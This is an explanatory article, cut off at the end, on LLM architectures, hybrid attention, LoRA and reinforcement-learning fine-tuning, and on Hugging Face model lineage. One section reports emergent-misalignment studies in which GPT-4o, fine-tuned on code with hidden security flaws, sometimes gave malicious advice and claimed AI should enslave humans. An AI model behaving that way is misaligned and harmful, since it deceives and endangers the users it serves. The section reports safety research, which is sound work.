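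VentureBeat also wrote that the new mechanism solves the precision and prefix-caching problems. This is plausible because every token keeps its own uncompressed keys and values, but Lai and colleagues report no tests of prefix caching or speculative decoding. The main change by M3 was that MiniMax had found an alternative that avoided most of the obstacles it had met with linear attention.

### The hardware lottery

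The Olmo Hybrid team met similar obstacles, which one member describes in the Interconnects newsletter article *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. The hybrid had needed far fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same knowledge score, and its smaller cache should have reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning too. But the kernels for recurrent layers in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, were much less developed than those for standard transformers. To get reliable scores, the team had to turn off two optimisations, one of them for shared prefixes, and store the recurrent state at higher precision. Generation slowed so much that reinforcement learning took more compute for the hybrid than for Olmo 3, even though Olmo 3 doesn't use grouped-query attention.

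Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this kind of problem in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is neural networks, which became practical only when researchers began running them on graphics chips developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

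Transformers suit these chips because attention and feed-forward layers consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. Their popularity gave engineers a reason to write better software for them. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, computes softmax attention in small tiles, so the chip doesn't move the whole table of attention scores in and out of its main memory. Serving programs such as vLLM build on kernels like this. Every improvement makes the standard design more efficient, so a new design running on kernels its developers have just written has to compete with years of this work.

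Even M3's sparse attention had to be fitted to the chip. Its kernel computes scores in tiles of 128 × 128, but one token's query heads fill only 16 rows of a tile. The kernel therefore processes eight tokens together when they have selected the same block. Blocks of 128 tokens make this efficient. In a smaller test, Lai and colleagues found that blocks of 32 tokens gave similar quality, so using the larger blocks sacrificed little. If smaller blocks had been much better, the design that suited the hardware would have been inferior.

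### Turning a trained transformer into a hybrid

A developer can convert a trained transformer into a hybrid instead of pretraining one from scratch. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) copy a transformer's attention matrices into Gated DeltaNet layers. They train these layers on 100 million tokens to reproduce the outputs of the attention layers they replace, then train the whole network on another 600 million to match the transformer's next-token probabilities. To choose which layers should keep full attention, they restore it to one layer at a time in an otherwise linear model and measure how much closer the model's predictions get to the transformer's. They estimate that this selection takes 5 to 6 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to pretrain Llama 3.

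The converted models lose some of their ability to find information in long texts. Qwen2.5-7B's score on RULER, the long-input test used for Olmo Hybrid, fell from 0.94 to 0.86 when a quarter of the layers had full attention, and the 1.5-billion-weight version's score fell from 0.87 to 0.54. Scores on short commonsense questions hardly changed, even with only one full-attention layer. But these questions are a poor test of attention, since a model whose layers could use only the latest 16 tokens also did well on them. The same caution applies to *Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2025), which reports competitive scores for a 30-billion-weight model converted with 5 billion tokens, but mostly on short tests.

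*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster way to make the selection. The method trains the weights together with a score for each layer, trying out different hybrids during the training. For models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, this takes 0.72 to 3.57 hours on one graphics chip, while the method of Li and colleagues takes at least 560 times as long.

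Even so, with one full-attention layer in four, Qwen3-1.7B's average on RULER fell from 87.7 to 74.5. Its average on LongBench, a set of more ordinary long-document tasks, rose slightly, from 32.4 to 33.8. The largest drop, from 95.7 to 58.8, was in variable tracking, where the model has to follow a chain of assignments through a text. This task is a simple form of multi-hop reasoning, so the result fits MiniMax's account of its hybrids' weakness, although a small converted model is only indirect evidence about M1.

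MiniMax did far more training in its own attempt at conversion. While developing M2, it took a full-attention model, replaced some of its full attention with sliding-window attention, and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table shows some of the scores in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The last three rows show scores for models that had further training on instructions.

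| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER, common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translation using a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

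Sun's explanation is that attention heads take on their roles early in pretraining. An induction head, for example, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, and a retrieval head fetches facts from far back in the text. If conversion confines such a head to a window of recent tokens, the head can no longer reach the earlier text it relies on, and continued training can hardly move its role elsewhere. The developer could leave these heads with full attention, but Sun considers it nearly impossible to find them all.

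The M3 experiments support this explanation. Lai and colleagues also converted a full-attention model to block selection, using 400 billion tokens. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. The heads could still draw on any part of the text, provided that the indexer selected the right block. But the conversion lowered performance on HumanEval, a programming test, where the model was about 3 points behind before the long-text training.

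Sliding windows can also work when a model has them from the start. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, found that models combining windows with some full-attention layers matched or beat full attention. It credits learnable attention sinks, which let a head put its weight on nothing when no earlier token is useful. Sun denies that sinks had anything to do with MiniMax's failure. Both accounts may be right, because a sink can't restore access to text outside the window for a head that already depends on it.

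### Lock-in or merit

Software can't fully explain why full attention has lasted. Sliding windows use the same softmax operation, and MiniMax had working code for them, which it accidentally left in M2's public release. MiniMax rejected sliding windows because the converted model did worse on long texts. The converted hybrids' lower scores on RULER aren't a software problem either, and are consistent with the limits on what a fixed-size state can hold.

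Lock-in better explains why alternatives took so long to arrive and why some still closely resemble the original design. Linear attention went years without a kernel that made it fast on real chips. Olmo Hybrid saved compute in pretraining but lost that advantage in reinforcement learning because the software was immature. MiniMax designed M3's attention around existing software.

These reports can't show how much each factor contributed. Some compare an alternative directly with full attention, as MiniMax did for sliding windows and sparse attention, but none tests how linear attention would perform with equally mature software. Each report also covers only the models of one developer, who chose what to report. Sun was defending a decision, and the M3 launch post was advertising a product. A developer that tried an alternative and dropped it before release may never have written about it.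 The serving problems have the best support, because two teams with different models and different linear layers reported much the same ones.

The difficulty of leaving the standard design is evidently not prohibitive, since 23 of the 138 models in Raschka's table have linear-attention layers. It may also be temporary. When Olmo Hybrid came out in early 2026, Interconnects expected the open software to need another three to six months to handle such models well. SGLang has since published instructions for running Kimi K3, a hybrid with 400 times as many weights as Olmo Hybrid.

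## Experiments on adapting one base model to many uses

Converting a transformer into a hybrid changes the model's design but is meant to preserve its behaviour. Developers far more often keep the design and change what the model does.

A transformer computes on vectors, which need not represent words, so the design alone does not determine what the model does. Google's Vision Transformer (2020) cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 squares and turns each into a vector, which takes the place of a token's embedding. Meta's ESM-2 (2022) uses amino acids as tokens and learned about proteins by predicting hidden amino acids, much as BERT predicted hidden words. OpenVLA (2024), from Stanford and several partners, controls robot arms. It divides the range of each part of a movement into 256 intervals and predicts an interval as if it were the next word.

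The Vision Transformer and ESM-2 started from random weights, so they share language models' design but not their trained weights. OpenVLA took its language component from Llama 2 7B and was trained further on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Like OpenVLA, most applications start from trained weights, and many never change them.

### Instructions and documents

The easiest way to specialise a model is to change its input. A developer can put instructions ahead of every conversation, or have a program search a collection of documents and paste the best matches into the prompt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, did both with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They described a search tool in its instructions and asked it questions that need two searches in sequence, such as what nationality a certain film's director is. The model had 64 attempts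 at each question, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. It answered 77 of 100 questions correctly at least once, without any training for the task.

Prompting takes space and computation each time the model runs. At 128 KiB per token, 2,000 tokens of instructions take up 250 MiB of Llama 3 8B's KV cache, though users with the same instructions can share it. Prompting also depends on what the model can already do with a prompt. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) had to show their base models eight solved problems before each new one, because the models could not reliably follow a plain instruction to answer a question.

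### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. For each weight, the software must also store a gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment, and Adam, the usual update rule, adds two running averages. If these three numbers take 4 bytes each, Llama 3 8B needs about 96 gigabytes for them, plus 16 gigabytes for its weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report on fine-tuning experiments, estimates that full fine-tuning needs roughly ten times as much hardware as running the model. Each finished version is another 16-gigabyte file.

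Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Training changes only B and A, and γ is a constant that scales the update. A query matrix in Llama 3 8B is 4,096 × 4,096, so it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 entries, 0.78 per cent as many. This limits the update, because each of its 4,096 rows must be a weighted sum of the same 16 rows in A. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base.

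A rank-16 adapter covering all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B contains about 42 million numbers and takes up 84 megabytes. A server could hold the base model and about 190 such adapters in the memory that two full copies of the model would need. Thinking Machines notes that vLLM and SGLang can already serve many adapters together. Two customers can use models that behave differently but share one copy of the base weights in memory.

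LoRA also reduces the computation needed for training, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of trained weights. For each token, full fine-tuning of an N × N matrix takes about 3N² multiplications: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back, and N² to work out the update. LoRA replaces the N² for the update with 6Nr for its two small matrices, where r is the rank. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67 per cent as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

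Thinking Machines compared adapters with full fine-tuning by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. Adapters of sufficient rank matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction or reasoning datasets. They did worse when the data contained more information than the adapter could store and, in some tests, when batches were large.

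Adapter placement also matters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even with about the same number of trainable weights (250 and 240 million). Early users of LoRA often adapted only attention, which may partly explain its reputation as a weaker substitute for full fine-tuning.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce and found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways. Models with the same test score may therefore still differ on inputs outside the test.

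### Preferences and checkable answers

Post-training can use good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or judgements of which of two answers is better (preference training). In the pipeline that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes, those judgements first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

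P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. People have to supply the comparisons, and any mistake in the reward model becomes something the language model can learn to exploit.

For mathematics and programming, a program can check the result instead. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a method that generates a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. To get each answer's score, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong,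 they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This signal carries little information, so tiny adapters can hold it. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, that is about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights. The rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers. DeepSeek needed 5.3 million of them to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek V3 by reinforcement learning alone.

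### Merging sibling models

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base can combine them without further training. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.56 in one model and to 0.48 in the other, the merged model has 0.52. This can work because corresponding weights in the two models usually still have the same function.

Separately trained models have no such correspondence, even if their designs are identical. Swapping two units in a feed-forward layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. But averaging the original network with the swapped one gives both units the same blended weights, so the merged network loses the distinction between them. Merging therefore depends on the models sharing a base model as well as a design. Even then, the merged model may not keep the skills of both, so developers still have to test it.

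Bansal and colleagues tried a related idea during training, averaging one update from reinforcement learning with one from supervised examples at every step. When each problem came with a single worked solution, the resulting models solved more problems within 32 tries than models trained by either method alone or by both in sequence. They were less likely to succeed on the first try.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

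Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use the base model's existing abilities more reliably. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 2 per cent but a pass@128 of 92 per cent (1 − 0.98¹²⁸). If training only makes rare successes more common, it should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k for large k about the same.

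Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained versions solved more problems on the first try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

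By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on long solutions that R1 wrote, beat its base model at every number of tries per problem. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns it learned from R1.

Base models' lead over trained models at high numbers of tries may come partly from lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight Qwen model outperformed its base at every number of tries up to 1,024. However, the reasoning was graded by an 8-billion-weight model, with some manual checks. Yue and colleagues had inspected the base model's reasoning on hard problems by hand, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school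 mathematics problems, and 5 of 6 from the AIME competition. They also found that base models overtook trained ones in programming given enough tries, and passing every test by luck is very unlikely there. Lucky answers may therefore explain part of the base models' lead in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

The curves don't always cross, either. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on AIME they crossed for a 7-billion-weight model but not for a 32-billion-weight one. It also warns that pass@k is sensitive to the settings used to generate answers.

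Reinforcement learning can lower a model's pass@32, the share of problems it solves at least once in 32 tries. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the training stage before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with a billion weights and applied different kinds of training to its checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's first-try accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent, and it also raised pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32.

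This can't fully explain the earlier result, because in their mathematics experiments Yue and colleagues also started from base models, without supervised fine-tuning. Their base models often needed tens or hundreds of tries to catch up, so a test that stops at 32 tries could miss the point where they do. Bansal and colleagues also left out runs that started from early checkpoints and failed to improve, so the 18 per cent figure shows what was possible at that stage rather than what was typical.

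### Abilities built from parts

Experiments with artificial tasks let researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained 100-million-weight models on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. Further reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model occasionally solved, improved pass@128 on longer problems, including those of 15 to 20 steps.

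Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separated the parts of a skill from their combination. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught small models the operations, sometimes added examples that combined them, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model. The table shows the percentage of new combined problems the models solved before and after reinforcement learning.

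| Model and earlier training | One try | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B, F and G separately | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |

The Qwen model performed each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it had no successes to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma did just as badly on the test problems, but according to its training logs it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. These rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from.

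Other results conflict on whether a model must see combinations of skills before reinforcement learning can help it combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but achieved nothing if the earlier training had included no combinations. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning maintained the ability to combine skills but did not create it. Qu, however, recounts that Yuan and colleagues got a model to learn combinations it had never been shown. Gemma's result suggests how both outcomes could happen, since a model that has seen no combinations may still produce a few by chance.

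A developer can also give the model correct solutions that it doesn't produce itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training in which they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the base. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the average fell by 0.5 points, though pass@256 rose by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and fell by 15 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

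These scores call for some caution. The DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen3-8B scored 0 on AIME 2024 on the first try in this test, while DeepSeek reported 86 per cent. A limit on answer length could cause this difference. If it did, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit.

### Longer tasks with tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning go further, and two studies have since tested this. Zhai and colleagues trained their search model on 200 questions, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating expert solutions. On questions that need two searches in sequence, reinforcement learning raised the number solved within 64 tries from 77 to 81 out of 100, while imitation lowered it to 73.

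The trained model's gain over the base is weak evidence. It solved five questions that the base had missed and missed one that the base had solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time. Even when the base missed a question in all 64 tries, its true success rate on that question could be as high as 4.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is more convincing, with nine questions solved only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation.

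In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the trained model had a clearer lead over the base, at up to 128 tries, on tasks such as revising a program after seeing test results. But it didn't choose better individual steps. Given the same situation in the programming task, it did better than the base in only 46.8 per cent of cases, compared with 67.3 per cent after the researchers had introduced an error. It had evidently become better at recovering from mistakes, which takes time, so its lead shrank and sometimes reversed when few turns were allowed.

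Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a new ability. These experiments give little reason to think that reinforcement learning creates skills with no trace in the base model. It can, however, teach a model to reliably complete a long task whose parts the base could already do, provided that the model sometimes succeeds during training. Counting that as a new ability is more useful for someone assessing a product, because a model that succeeds half the time poses very different risks from one that succeeds once in a thousand tries. None of the models named in these comparisons has more than 32 billion weights, so the results may differ in the largest models.

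### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes included malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Such answers made up about 20 per cent of its responses to eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

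The most informative control used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the code itself can't have caused it. More likely, the model learned to imitate a character who would secretly give people dangerous code.

The same paper supports this explanation by intervening inside a model. It identifies a few directions in the vectors passed between layers that are shared by harmful examples from four unrelated fields and are already present before fine-tuning. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of a vector that lies along it, so removing the first axis from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the model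 before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers at rates up to 45.4 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the directions changed the behaviour both ways.

Further studies have confirmed the effect but made it look less uniform. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it occurs in several model families and even with a single rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. They also found that some previously reported internal signs of misalignment did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

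A single misalignment rate can also mislead because some of the bad behaviour may predate the fine-tuning or come from fine-tuning of any kind. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of answers at first, 5 per cent after harmless fine-tuning, and 12 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. The harmful content accounts for 7 of those 12 percentage points. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of misbehaviour this way, with a matched harmless dataset for each harmful one.

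Researchers still dispute why the effect spreads so widely. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes most explanations for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines how similar the base model's representations of the data are, and asks whether the spread would be surprising given those representations.

### What the base still determines

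The same base model can become a helpful assistant or a malicious one, and the difference can fit in an adapter with a few million parameters. A safety test of the base model, or of one version made from it, therefore doesn't show that the other versions are safe. Even a version fine-tuned for a seemingly harmless purpose needs its own tests, on subjects both inside and outside its fine-tuning data.

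Fine-tuning normally keeps the number of layers the same, so the limits on what the model can compute in one pass still apply. An adapter also leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing it restores the base model exactly.

What the base model has learned also affects how well later training works. Bansal and colleagues found that making a model four times as large improved its scores on competition mathematics but hardly changed how much it gained from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics and reasoning, to the original 50 billion made that gain much larger. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found a similar dependence when they put familiar arithmetic into an unfamiliar setting. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over when the new setting made up 1 per cent of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1 per cent or less.

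The base model may help predict how fine-tuning will go wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning harms a model's answers to some questions much more than others. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, developers could use the base model to decide which questions to test first in every version made from it.

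## Records of descent: how many products rest on the same weights

A developer who wants to test every version of a base model first has to find them. The main record for open-weight models is Hugging Face, where uploaders can tag a model with the one they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the tags of all 1.86 million models then on the site and linked each model to its declared parent.

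The recorded links between models cover fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies. A quantised copy stores the same weights in fewer bits, so the model fits on a smaller machine. It behaves much like the original, while a fine-tune may behave very differently. Two families of the same size can therefore differ a lot in how much their members have in common.

IBM's Granite 3.1 family has 147 models. The original model has 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantised copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have descendants, but through them the family reaches five generations. Elsewhere on the site, some lines run to nearly 40 generations, counting only the first-listed parent of each merged model.

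Most families are broad rather than deep. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child and 40,922 chains from grandparent to grandchild, so about 21 per cent of the fine-tunes came from another fine-tune. They also counted 119.8 million pairs of siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent). Each pair has two members, so a fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings on average (2 × 119.8 million / 191,072). The average is so high because a few parents have thousands of children.

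Earlier maps were much smaller. Laufer and colleagues recount that in 2023 Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford introduced Ecosystem Graphs, which described AI development as a network and initially covered 128 models. By early 2025, Horwitz and colleagues had published a dataset of 1.1 million models from Hugging Face.

Every link in the newer map depends on what uploaders declare, so a model with no tag looks like a new base. The method also treats each size of a model as a separate base, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B start separate families. This is correct for counting shared weights, though the two sizes may well have been trained on much the same text.

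### Licences and model cards down the line

A derivative inherits its parent's weights but not always its licence. In about 48,000 of 320,065 declared links (15 per cent), the child had a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes were from a stricter licence to a looser one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of that licence. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these conditions.

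Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness may also explain some of it, since an uploader can pick a familiar licence from a list without reading the parent model's.

A parent's model card (the page describing a model's training, uses and risks) is also about twice as long, on average, as its child's. Around 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", probably because the fine-tuning software produced them. The base model's developer can't know what a stranger's fine-tuning changed, so if the derivative's card doesn't explain it, a user has to find out by testing.

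The study also found that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. But it compared metadata, such as labels for licence, language and software, so the finding is little evidence of whether siblings behave alike.

### Counting Qwen's descendants

The base models that developers build on have changed quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models. It counts a derivative only if it declares one of these as its base and has more than five downloads, and it excludes copies that were only converted for local use. By this count, the share of new derivatives built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, then fell to 11 per cent.

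The total number of Qwen derivatives is less certain. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, put it at 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, and found that Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 a day. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. By the end of November, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about the site's autumn report. That increase roughly matches the daily rate, so Hugging Face's two counts are consistent. Alibaba probably used a broader count, perhaps including other sites.

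Part of the total consists of repackaged models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published 54 of them. The conversions make up almost a fifth of the 151,448 derivatives, if that total includes them.

A bigger problem is that Qwen is a brand covering many sets of weights. Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August, so Hugging Face's count averages about 330 derivatives per model. The popular ones must have far more, and some of the 460 are versions of others. Even so, two products "built on Qwen" may share no trained weights. Someone who finds a flaw in Qwen3-8B has no reason to assume it affects 69 per cent of new derivatives, unless the flaw came from data used across the whole brand.

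Claims about countries need the same caution. Most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American developers released in the first seven months of 2026 derived from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on the August report. But that count includes models that were quantised, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips, as well as fine-tuned ones. The chip maker AMD, for instance, uploaded many converted versions of very large models and released no original base model of that size. American developers also trained some large models of their own, including Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series.

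### Downloads and actual use

Many derivatives have hardly any users. In the August report, 85.6 per cent of models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of all models accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because they can understate or overstate it. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and then run a large service on its own copy. Automated software may fetch the same small model repeatedly. Hugging Face logged 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into vectors, in seven months of 2026. By contrast, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted at most one download per user per day and found 2.2 billion for all models together between June 2020 and August 2025.

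Longpre and colleagues often count only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to further reduce the effect of old software. For models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 per cent of downloads. The largest share, 16.4 per cent, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models. The name on a download is therefore often not the name of the developer who trained the weights. In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues correct for this by crediting each download to the base model's developer.

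They also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.5 when two developers each have half the downloads, and 0.1 when ten each have a tenth. It fell steeply after late 2022, when thousands of people began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and started to rise again in 2025. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79 per cent of downloads in 2022, but only about 40 per cent by 2025. When the data is not available, people who use the same weights are all affected by training data they cannot examine.

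Records of requests give a different ranking again. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of the tokens processed there by open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later, although Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in January 2026, with 31.1 and 27.2 per cent. The zero may be misleading, because OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most-used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues also distrust OpenRouter's data because it covers a limited range of models and users.

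None of these family trees covers the closed models, which probably matter more. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. A company that privately fine-tunes an open or closed model has no reason to list the result anywhere. Derivative counts are good evidence of which open models developers like to build on, but they can't be converted into the number of products or people that depend on one set of weights.

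### Several names for one set of weights

Developers sometimes say that two products share a model. Anthropic stated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Evidence about the underlying model's capabilities is therefore relevant to both products, but evidence about which requests Fable refuses does not apply to Mythos because the safeguards differ.

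*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot also put sparse attention into some of K3.1 Pro's layers, so comparing the two designs could make the newer model seem less closely related to K3 than it is.

Descent can be less visible when one company builds on another's model. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese models in American products. It quotes Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as planning to explore phasing out open-weight models from China because of geopolitical risk. The quoted statement is consistent with Faisal's account but doesn't mention Composer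 2 or Kimi. A programmer who used both Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 to get independent opinions on a piece of code would have been consulting two closely related models.

The origin of Fireworks' Ember-1 is less clear. Raschka notes that it inherited Kimi K3's architecture, but that doesn't settle whether Fireworks also took the weights. The models were released at most two months apart, which is very little time to pretrain a model of K3's size from scratch, so if Ember-1 is anywhere near as large, Fireworks probably started from K3's weights. Timing is only circumstantial evidence, though, as is the separate tokenizer of Mistral Large 3. Comparing the weights would be much more convincing in both cases.

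### Testing for descent that nobody declared

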